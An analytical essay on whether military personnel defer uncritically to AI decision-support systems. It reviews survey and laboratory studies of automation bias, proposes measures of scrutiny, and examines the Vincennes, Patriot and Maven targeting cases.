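# Do Servicemembers Defer Uncritically to Military AI? The Claim, Its Critics and the Experiments

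## The claim and the scholars who dispute it

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, compare plans and propose targets. People still have the authority to accept or refuse its recommendations, but scholars disagree about how they use that authority. Some argue that servicemembers come to accept a machine's advice without real scrutiny. Others, who survey servicemembers or test them in experiments, report that the people they studied are selective about AI and sometimes reluctant to use it.

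In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, reported a survey experiment in which senior US officers' trust in AI depended on what a system was for, how well it worked and who oversaw it. He writes that this contradicts earlier analyses, "often driven by qualitative and non-falsifiable methods", in which scholars claim that servicemembers "uncritically defer to machines for decision-making". He is saying that these scholars are wrong about servicemembers and that their methods could not have revealed the error, since a claim is falsifiable only if some possible observation would count against it.

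He cites one work for the view he rejects, a 2017 publication by Verdiesen, so it is unclear how many scholars hold the view in that form. His own position is also closer to theirs than the quotation suggests. He grants that servicemembers can defer to AI because they assume it is reliable, and can discount evidence against its recommendations. He also worries that servicemembers may be so sceptical of AI that they keep intervening and lose whatever benefit it offered.

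### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that gives a human information or a recommendation, which the human may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s. The early ones relied on hand-built decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer from the same inputs. The newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and users often cannot follow how they get from input to output.

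Intelligence staffs use these systems to pick vehicles out of drone footage or to combine satellite images with intercepted communications. Planners can use them to simulate how an adversary might respond to a move and to compare courses of action. In targeting, the software can detect objects, nominate some as targets, rank those targets and suggest a weapon. A map of detected vehicles leaves an officer more to decide than a ranked list of targets does. Wood and colleagues ask writers to specify whether a system advises, recommends or executes, because an objection to one system may not apply to another.

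The people who receive the output also vary. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, advises commanders on when to authorise such a system and how to qualify its operators. But the output will often reach an analyst first. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

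*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised the whole sequence with one such system, the Maven Smart System. For example, a satellite photographs a wood with a rocket launcher parked at its edge, and a computer-vision algorithm (software that recognises objects in pictures) highlights a shape as a possible launcher. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a detection tool in the same programme spares analysts the time of searching an entire image but does not replace them. An analyst reviews the highlighted shape and dismisses it or passes it on. Staff then establish the location, filter out anything they may not lawfully strike, and rank the launcher against other targets. Someone chooses it, the staff match it with a munition and a firing unit, and a request goes up the chain of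 command, where a commander approves or refuses it. After a strike, analysts examine the damage.

Several people along this route could have said no. The commander who gave the final approval may not have looked at the original photograph, and may have relied on the analyst to do so.

Writers on military AI describe the human's place in such a sequence as in, on or off the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. A human on the loop supervises a system that can proceed by itself, and can step in to stop it. With the human off the loop, the system operates without oversight. Writers use these terms inconsistently. Lushenko describes people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations as on the loop, although a commander whose approval a strike requires would be in the loop on the stricter definition. Nadibaidze and colleagues use both "in the loop"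 and "on the loop" for decision support, and add that neither position guarantees the quality of a person's judgment, since someone with the power of approval can still approve recommendations without scrutiny.

### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform as it should. An analyst trusts software if she expects it to recognise launchers correctly. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. The analyst relies on the software when she reports a launcher because the software has marked one. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. She may trust the software and still examine every image, or distrust it and forward its results anyway because forty more images are waiting.

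Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably. This definition treats the behaviour as part of the attitude. His respondents, however, rated their trust in imagined systems on a five-point scale, and none of them had to act on a machine's advice or refuse it.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, the software misses a launcher under camouflage netting, and the analyst, who would have noticed it in her own search, moves on to the next image. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when the software marks a fuel lorry as a launcher and the analyst reports a launcher. Following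 the software may be sensible if it is right nearly every time and she has no better source, so doing so is not in itself automation bias.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when it is the better guide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates it with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By its account, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and relied on its own mistaken judgment. *Machine Failing* (2024) accepts that human error played a part, but treats procurement officials' and defence contractors' choices about the software as central to the risk of an accident. The example is therefore not clear-cut, because the software's design may have made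 it easier for the crew to misjudge a correct output.

### Two bodies of scholarship

Mainstream scholarship on military AI consists of work in security studies and political science that tests hypotheses, often with surveys and experiments. Researchers study what makes servicemembers trust a system more or less, and when they follow its advice. Typically they write down a prediction, vary some feature of a scenario at random, and compare the answers. Lushenko registered his study in advance with nine expectations, and the results gave little support to two of them. Kahn and colleagues tested two opposite predictions, that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point would show more automation bias than the general public and that they would show less, by comparing the two groups on a target-identification task. The evidence in this literature is usually a number, such as a trust rating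 or the share of people who changed an answer after receiving advice. Random variation allows researchers to say what caused a difference. But the setting is artificial, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Critical scholars in ethics, law, science and technology studies and critical military studies ask how AI reshapes human judgment and responsibility. The individual's opinion of the machine is only a small part of that question. In a report published by the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze and colleagues examine what happens to human agency when people and machines share the work of a decision. They define agency as the capacity to understand a situation, decide deliberately and act in a way that preserves responsibility. They are wary even of the word "support", because it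 implies that the software helps.

They drew on academic work, policy reports and journalism, along with their own observations at events such as the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva. These sources provide material that a survey cannot, including accounts of how armies have used these systems in Gaza and Ukraine, but most of it is second-hand. In the report, they acknowledge that they could not verify the accounts independently and that, without privileged access, they found it difficult to establish what part a system played in any particular use of force. They ask readers to take the cases as indications of a trend.

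Their conclusion is therefore more modest than the claim Lushenko attacks. They say that in certain situations there is a risk that people will not be involved enough or think critically enough. A survey in which officers express discerning views about AI does not contradict this, because officers can hold such views and still have too little time to apply them.

The two literatures also tend to cover different levels of war. Lushenko's article, part of a special issue that Erskine and Miller edited on AI and the decision to go to war, concerns AI in strategic decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details about strategic uses. As of September 2024, most of the reported examples they could find came from the operational and tactical levels, where units find and strike targets. Lushenko argues that servicemembers' attitudes probably carry over from one level to another. That is plausible,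 but he did not test it, and he suggests that scholars who doubt it adapt his survey.

The labels "mainstream" and "critical" are loose, and many authors' work fits both. Lauren Kahn, who ran the West Point experiment with Horowitz and Samotin, has warned about military AI as sternly as many critics. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use it and over-rely on it. She does not conclude that people should always intervene more. She points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

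The critics also conduct and cite empirical research. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Lushenko lists among the critics of AI in war, co-wrote a 2024 study of military attitudes with him. According to Lushenko, it found that servicemembers did not favour handing decisions over to machines entirely. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in their discussion of automation bias. The dispute is more about how widely such findings apply than about whether experiments have any value.

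### What people think, what they do and what organisations make of it

The dispute is confused partly because it conflates three questions that need different evidence. One is what servicemembers think of AI. A survey can answer that, within the usual limits of self-reporting, and Lushenko's does.

The claim that servicemembers defer uncritically to military AI is about what they do, so it depends mainly on evidence of their behaviour. To collect that evidence, a researcher has to give people advice that is sometimes wrong, leave them free to reject it, and record what happens. Reported scepticism is only indirect evidence.

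Military organisations also affect how much their members' judgment counts. Superiors and procedures determine how many images an analyst must clear in an hour, and whether someone who refuses is thanked or reprimanded. CSET distinguishes the biases of individual users from those of organisations, which may rush a decision or assign too few people to it because they overestimate what the software can do. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues regard over-reliance as chiefly a human error, except where standard procedures tell operators to carry out algorithmic recommendations without critical thinking. A unit with such procedures would follow the machine's recommendations even if every member were sceptical of it.

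There is some evidence that organisations differ in how much they trust automated systems. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 brief on automation bias compared the US Army's use of the Patriot missile system with the US Navy's use of AEGIS. The Army's practice leaned toward trusting the system and the Navy's toward trusting the human. They attribute such differences to training, doctrine and operating procedures, which a survey of individual officers' attitudes could easily miss.

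## When relying on a machine counts as uncritical

A person defers uncritically to a machine when she accepts advice from it that she could have checked, without making any check that could have led her to reject it. To call a missile crew's reliance uncritical, we therefore need to know what the crew could have checked and what it did check. Knowing that the crew's organisation trusts its equipment is not enough, because the crew may still examine the equipment's output.

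Without the condition about advice, every hasty decision would count as uncritical reliance, including an analyst's snap judgment of a photograph that no software had processed. But the absence of a mark on an image can also be advice. An analyst who skips an unmarked image without looking at it has accepted the software's result that it contains no launcher.

Reliance counts as uncritical only if the person could have checked the machine's advice, because people shouldn't be blamed for their circumstances. Kahn and colleagues made the same allowance in their experiment with West Point cadets. In some of the harder rounds, they hid one of the three features that distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so participants could not verify the advice by eye. The researchers counted cases of automation bias only in the easier rounds.

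Without the condition about checking, every acceptance would be uncritical, and an operator could prove her independence only by refusing. The check must also be capable of changing the result. An analyst who opens the image but would have approved the recommendation whatever the image showed has not made such a check. Neither has an analyst who compares the software's mark with a map that takes its data from the same software, because the map will repeat any error. Someone who refused every recommendation unread would count as deferring to the machine if the condition about acceptance were dropped.

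The criterion applies to one acceptance at a time. The claim that servicemembers defer uncritically is about how often this happens and among whom, so a single careless approval or refusal does not settle it.

### Hard cases

An operator who checks a recommendation, finds it correct and accepts it has not deferred uncritically. Neither has one who checks carefully but overlooks an error and approves a bad target. She has made a mistake, perhaps a culpable one, but her check could have stopped the strike.

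Suppose instead that she approves the recommendation unread and it happens to be right. By this criterion she deferred uncritically, because she would have approved a wrong one in the same way. Researchers often classify such cases differently, since they look at outcomes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as behaviour, such as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating a decision inappropriately. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues coded following correct advice as "correct use", regardless of how the participant decided to follow it. This makes sense for counting harmful errors, but it misses operators who were right by luck. Raees and Papangelis (2026) do consider them in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, pointing out that people who accept everything from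 an accurate system can perform well while merely complying.

Uncritical deference is therefore different from over-reliance. An operator may have good grounds for accepting a very accurate system's output unread. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) observe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that confidence in a system can rest on outside data about its reliability, even if the user does not understand how it works. A poor test record could have led the operator to reject the system altogether, but a good one will not help her notice the one fuel lorry that the software has marked as a launcher. She has thought about the system but not about the recommendation. I would still call that uncritical deference in the individual case, without implying that she was wrong to defer.

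An operator who has no time to check anything does not meet the criterion for uncritical reliance, because no check was possible. Whoever set the pace is more responsible than she is. But operators usually have time to check some recommendations and not others. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that complacency about automation occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It is hard to say which checks were possible in that situation. One could ask whether a competent colleague with the same workload would have made the check, and whether the operator was free to withhold approval until somebody had looked. If she was free to do so, a check was possible, though it would have caused a delay.

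Orders raise a similar problem. An operator ordered to approve whatever the software recommends can look at the image, but nothing she finds will change the result, so the organisation that gave the order is the one deferring to the software.

An operator who distrusts the system but approves its recommendation unread has still deferred uncritically, although a survey would record her as a sceptic.

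An operator who rejects all of a system's advice does not defer to it, but if she never checks the advice, she may be just as uncritical as one who always accepts it unchecked. Where the system's judgement is better than hers, she also shows algorithm aversion. If all servicemembers behaved this way, the claim that they defer to machines would be false, but that would not show that they scrutinise the advice.

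### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Suppose an operator approved 95 percent of a system's recommendations. If the system was right 95 percent of the time, an operator who caught every error would have approved the same share.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect sensible people to accept a good system's advice often. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who must decide whether something is a real signal, helped by a system that classifies cases as signal or noise. The person does best by using two thresholds, requiring less evidence when the system has raised an alert and more when it has not. Giving weight to the machine's advice is therefore part of using it well, and the acceptance rate does not show whether a person weighed that advice against the evidence or accepted it without thinking.

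To tell the two apart, one has to know which recommendations were right. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Operator A accepts all of them. Operator B accepts 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Operator C accepts 38 percent at random. Operator D examines all the recommendations but judges them poorly, accepting 64 right ones and 12 wrong ones.

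Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. For B it is 72/80 − 4/20, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An operator who accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong would score 1.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
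| B, checks well | 72 | 4 | 76 | 0.7 | 88 |
| C, accepts at random | about 30 | about 8 | 38 | about 0 | about 43 |
| D, checks poorly | 64 | 12 | 76 | 0.2 | 72 |

B and D accept the same number of recommendations, but B is far better at telling good advice from bad. C looks the most independent of the four but exercises no judgment.

A makes more correct decisions than D, even though only D tries to assess the recommendations. D accepts 8 fewer wrong recommendations than A but refuses 16 more right ones, so D does less harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than twice as bad as refusing a right one. That could easily be true in targeting, where accepting a wrong recommendation may kill civilians, although refusing a right one can also lead to deaths if the launcher keeps firing.

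Discrimination is limited evidence of scrutiny. A score of 0 does not prove that an operator never checked, because someone who studied every image but could not tell a launcher from a lorry would also score about 0. A score well above 0 over many decisions is hard to get by luck, but it does not show how the operator achieved it. She might have accepted only recommendations that the software gave a high confidence score. This is a kind of check, since it can lead to rejection, but it relies on the software to give its own errors low confidence scores. B's score of 0.7 also does not mean that she checked all 76 recommendations she accepted.

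### Advice that changes a person's mind

People can also agree with a machine without relying on it. An analyst who reports a launcher that the software also recognised might have reported it without the software. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, names this as a drawback of counting how often people follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice. The count cannot show whether people told correct advice from incorrect or their own opinions simply overlapped with the machine's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's recommendation, given that it differs from her own, so reliance is undefined when the two agree.

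Some scoring methods ignore whether the machine's advice changed the person's answer. Under the older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person counts as over-relying if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the machine and keep it.

A common remedy is to ask for the person's answer before she sees the advice and examine only the cases where the two conflict. Researchers then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often she adopts the machine's answer when it is right and hers was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when it is right and the machine's is wrong. With yes-or-no answers, adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives her discrimination, or how well she tells right advice from wrong, in the cases where she and the machine disagree.

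*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten civilian datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, among them dermatologists looking at skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer in 34 percent of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. By this calculation, discrimination among these disagreements was 0.34 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.14.

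That is poor discrimination, but it hardly looks like deference, because people mostly stuck to what they already thought even though the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. Berger and colleagues separate the two tendencies with signal detection theory, a way of measuring how people tell a signal from noise. H is the rate at which a person follows correct advice, and F is the rate at which she follows incorrect advice. The theory converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, written z(H) and z(F). Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and is higher for people who distinguish good advice from bad. Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and is negative for people who tend to accept advice whatever its quality and positive for people who tend to reject it.

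The invented operator B has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.2, so she discriminates well and leans slightly towards acceptance. Operator C has a d′ of 0 and, because she rejects more than she accepts, a c of about 0.3. Operator A's rates are both 1, for which z is infinite, so a researcher would have to adjust them slightly before using the formulas. Uncritical deference should appear as low sensitivity together with a strong lean towards acceptance, since low sensitivity alone would not distinguish A from C. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that researchers who record only accuracy and agreement can miss changes in how much evidence a user demands, because two designs may produce equally accurate users who apply different standards.

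Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction, measured by how much each kind of error lowers a person's score. They calculate the best score a person could reach by always choosing whichever judgment, hers or the machine's, was more likely to be right. They then calculate the best score available to someone who followed the machine exactly as often as she did. The gap between those two scores is her loss from following it too often or too seldom. Any further shortfall comes from following it on the wrong occasions. On this approach, the right level of reliance could be 100 percent if the machine was more likely to be right in every disagreement.

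All of these calculations require the person's own answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with more than one step, in which participants usually answered before seeing the advice. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it stops participants from anchoring on the machine's recommendation. It is a drawback for measuring uncritical deference, because a participant who has already answered has examined the problem herself, which is most of what checking involves. An analyst whose software has highlighted a shape before she opens the image may never form her own opinion. Experiments that require an answer first may therefore find less uncritical deference than occurs in ordinary use.

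### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure is stated trust, which researchers use because it is easy to collect. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recorded some subjective rating, such as confidence, trust or mental effort. But people can give a system a high rating because it agrees with them, and the rating does not show whether they would have caught its errors.

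The switching rate measures behaviour, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it by dividing the number of times users changed to the system's answer by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. Suppose two analysts each disagree with the software ten times and switch five times, one in the five cases where the software is right and the other in five where it is wrong. Both have a switching rate of 50 percent, although only the first switched to correct answers. The rate also doesn't record why users switched or kept their answer. An analyst may switch because she looked again and saw her mistake, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who do not switch may be confident in their first answer.

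For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For example, an officer estimates that a column contains 20 vehicles, the software reports 40, and she revises her estimate to 35. Her weight of advice is (35 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The formula is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate. It also doesn't measure whether 40 was correct or whether she recounted before revising her estimate. An officer who recounted the vehicles, found 40 and changed her answer would have a weight of 1, even though she checked the advice before accepting it.

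The time an operator spends on a decision seems a more direct measure of uncritical reliance, but it is most useful when it is too short for any check at all. An operator who approves a strike in two seconds has probably not examined the image. Time can also mislead, because an experienced analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance, and a novice may stare at the screen for a minute while thinking about something else.

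Records of what people looked up are the best evidence of the four conditions because they show directly whether someone checked. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether users of language models click on sources and ask follow-up questions. They suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may signal overreliance even when the usual measures look fine, so tracking it would help identify an operator who was merely lucky. But a log that shows an analyst opened the original photograph doesn't show whether she would have rejected the recommendation if the photograph had contradicted it. It also omits any check she made in her head, such as remembering that her own side had parked lorries in that wood.

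Researchers can close some of these gaps by planting errors and recording what participants look up. Ibrahim and colleagues propose studies with planted errors for language models, whose long answers may be partly right. Outside such studies, the correct answer is often unknown. A unit that strikes the targets it accepts may later learn whether those recommendations were right, but it is less likely to find out about the ones it rejected.

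### Calibrated trust and unknown error rates

Many writers on military AI want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. An analyst with calibrated trust might rely on a detector in clear daylight but doubt it in snow, where it often errs. Horowitz and Kahn describe appropriate reliance as proportionate to a system's expected performance and accuracy. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues use "justified confidence" to mean expectations that match a system's actual accuracy.

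Lushenko notes that other scholars call the kind of trust he studies "calibrated trust." But that trust rests on a perception of reliability, which can be wrong, and he concedes that users' trust may amount to over-reliance. His survey can show which features of a system raise or lower officers' trust, but not whether that trust was calibrated in the stricter sense, because the systems he described were imaginary and had no track record for it to match.

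The main objection to calibrated trust as a standard is that it requires a known error rate. It is unclear how much operators in current wars know about their systems' errors, but there are reasons to expect that they know little. Developers measure accuracy on test images, and an enemy who drapes launchers in netting or builds decoys will produce images unlike those in the test. The software may also change between the test and the battle. Even the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment received no error rate and learned only that an adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

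Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge an AI's accuracy may lack information, and that developers could tell them how it performed on data kept out of its training. The more closely that data resembled the battlefield, the more this would help. Users can also roughly calibrate their trust without a number if they know that a detector does badly in snow or was not trained on a certain type of vehicle. Developers sometimes display a confidence score with each output for the same purpose, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that the benefits of such scores, and of training the people who oversee a system, appear inconsistent.

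Even calibrated trust would not rule out uncritical deference. Operator A might know that the system is right 80 percent of the time, trust it accordingly, and still accept all 100 recommendations without reading them. An analyst who doesn't know how often the software errs can still check its output by opening the photograph and seeing that the supposed launcher is a fuel lorry.

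## The argument that human oversight becomes routine approval

Critics of military AI doubt that the analyst will open the photograph. They argue that people rely too heavily on automated aids even in calm conditions, and that war makes this worse because targets arrive quickly, staffs have too much to do and superiors expect results. The newer systems are also opaque, so nobody can work out in the minutes or seconds available how they reached an output. The critics conclude that the human in the loop approves what the software proposes without judging it.

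No single critic makes every step of this argument. Psychologists provided the evidence about automated aids, and lawyers, political scientists and philosophers added the claims about war. Some of these critics are concerned with how an officer thinks, others with the procedures and software she uses.

### Who defers, the officer or the army?

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, come closest to the claim that Lushenko attacks. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They argue that commanders and staffs who repeatedly defer to AI, especially when short of time, may lose some of their own judgment. The idea comes from Aristotle, who held that people learn through practice to see what matters in a particular situation and act on it, an ability he called practical wisdom. An officer who leaves the deliberating to software gets less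 practice, even if the software's answers are better than her own. Ringquist and Thompson do not estimate how many officers defer in this way. They use the war in Gaza to illustrate how fast targeting has become, but decline to assess the officers involved.

Sparrow and another philosopher, Adam Henschke, imagine an army with deference to AI built into its design. Other writers had pictured future units as centaurs, with a human mind directing a machine's strength. Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs, in which AI makes the decisions and people do the dirty work in the field. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the consequences for armies in a podcast conversation, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. A soldier sent by a computer to guard a checkpoint is obeying an order, and may be no more able to examine the reasons for it than if a general had sent her. The minotaur argument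 is mostly a forecast, and it concerns strategic decisions more than the choice of individual targets.

Most of the other critics make claims about institutions. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They base this on the reported Israeli use of such systems. It could happen even to a diligent officer, because if she studies all five buildings the software nominates, she has still not considered the ones it left out.

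Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, make the institutional claim most explicitly, arguing that armies nominally satisfy the requirement for a human in the loop but undermine it in practice. They name automation bias as only one cause, alongside incentives, political resistance to accountability, geopolitical pressure and the systems' opacity.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, compare autonomous weapons with historical cases of systematic killing. According to a summary from Utrecht University, they argue that when targeting becomes a computerised routine, the people carrying it out lose authority, control and their sense of responsibility. They discuss weapons that select their own targets, so their argument applies to decision-support systems only by analogy.

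Nadibaidze and colleagues write that operators could over-trust a system's outputs and end up "rubber stamping" them, even when they know that relying on the system may lead to mistakes. The software's design, the army's doctrine and the politics of the war all affect how operators respond, so the researchers don't treat this as a failing of the operators alone.

These critics mostly qualify their claims with "can", "may" and "risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which concerns autonomy in weapons, is blunter. It holds that the conditions that make autonomy attractive to armies are exactly those in which automation bias is most intense and "a human fail-safe is structurally absent". Applied literally to decision support, this would mean that no operator ever stops a bad recommendation, and very few of the other critics would go that far.

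Evidence that servicemembers distrust AI would count against the claim about individuals much more than against the claim about institutions. On individuals, Henschke accepts in the podcast that if he warns people not to trust AI and they turn out not to trust it, there is no problem. But institutions may still adopt AI that their members distrust. Lushenko himself says in the same conversation that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the military leadership thinks it needs AI to keep its advantage over adversaries.

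### Over-reliance in the laboratory

In the best-known early experiment on automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simple simulated flight. The students carried out a tracking task while watching gauges, and had to respond when a gauge showed certain events. Some worked with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the others worked without it. The gauges were always right, but the aid was only usually right.

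When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Mosier, Skitka and other colleagues had found something similar among airline pilots a year earlier. In a flight simulator, pilots shut down an engine after receiving a false fire warning that none of the other instruments supported. Yet they had told the researchers that such a warning would not by itself convince them that there was a fire. This difference between what the pilots said and what they did is a reason for caution about any survey of officers.

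Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to military decision aids in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where circumstances change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable, and wanted operators to take an active part in each decision. Her advice was about design and rested largely on aviation research. Cummings also ran experiments in which operators redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, mainly to learn how many missiles one person could supervise.

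The founding experiments on automation bias tested students and airline pilots, not servicemembers. Military evidence has grown slowly since then, and in 2026 Kahn and colleagues still described behavioural research on automation bias in military contexts as limited.

The students' errors come close to uncritical deference as defined here, because the students accepted advice they could have checked against the gauges. But the error rates don't show whether a student who followed a wrong recommendation had ignored the gauges or had read them and believed the aid anyway. Reading the gauges and then discounting them is a different failure from ignoring them, and probably needs a different remedy.

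Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for military software, better systems will produce fewer errors, but their users will catch a smaller share of them. For example, if a detector errs 20 times in 100 and its analyst catches 15 of the errors, 5 get through. If an improved detector errs only 5 times in 100 and its analyst, who has stopped expecting errors, catches 1, then 4 get through. An army could fairly call this progress because fewer errors get through, even though a critic could fairly call the second analyst a rubber stamp.

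How far the laboratory findings apply to servicemembers depends on whether training can prevent over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues think over-reliance is primarily a human-factors and training issue, and armies train people more intensively than most employers do. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Neither position settles the question for the military, because most of the studies in the review came from civilian settings, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' training shaped how they used the advice.

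### Air defence crews in 1988 and 2003

The standard counter-example to the claim that people follow machines is the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. The USS Vincennes shot the airliner down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct output from the ship's AEGIS system.

The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker version of that account. AEGIS recorded that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and associated it with a code used by Iranian fighters. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out at the time that AEGIS could not tell one type of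 aircraft from another. The system therefore never identified the aircraft as an airliner, although it provided correct data from which somebody could have drawn that conclusion.

This is still evidence against the claim that crews generally believe their machines. But it is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew did not consider and reject a recommendation. It isn't an example of uncritical deference either, because the captain acted on what his own people told him.

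The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 look more like what the critics describe. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

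The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery had sent a signal requesting the aircraft's identity and received no reply. Much of its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily find out what other units knew. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

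It is not clear from this evidence that the crew deferred uncritically. The identification signal was a check, since a friendly reply could have stopped the launch. The crew could also have waited, but waiting might have killed them if the track had really been a missile aimed at their radar. The Defense Science Board's finding fits the institutional claim much better. The Army had set the system to operate largely on its own and taught its operators to trust it, so a crew with one minute to decide and few other sources of information was unlikely to disagree with it.

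In both cases, people accepted information that fitted the threat they feared, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Neither "deference" nor "aversion" describes this pattern. The Vincennes crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats that morning and expected an attack, and the Patriot crews expected missiles. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly write that people are especially likely to rubber-stamp an output that matches what they already believe. If so, a sceptical officer may be able to reject a machine's advice but be less likely to do so when it reports a threat she was already looking for. Two disasters can't establish this, particularly as nobody investigates the times a crew correctly held its fire.

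### Speed and workload

Critics put most emphasis on how little time operators have. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a study of the Ukrainian armed forces by Vitaliy Goncharuk, who reports that only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it. He thinks this is hardly enough for a balanced decision, and that the human in the loop may become a "formality". He is probably right about the formality, but an operator with two seconds has no chance to check anything, so she does not defer uncritically in the sense used here. Whoever chose a procedure that allows so little time had already made the important decision.

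The American evidence is more informative because it includes a comparison. A senior US targeting expert told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven system (45 seconds each), compared with 30 without it (two minutes each). He described the process of agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

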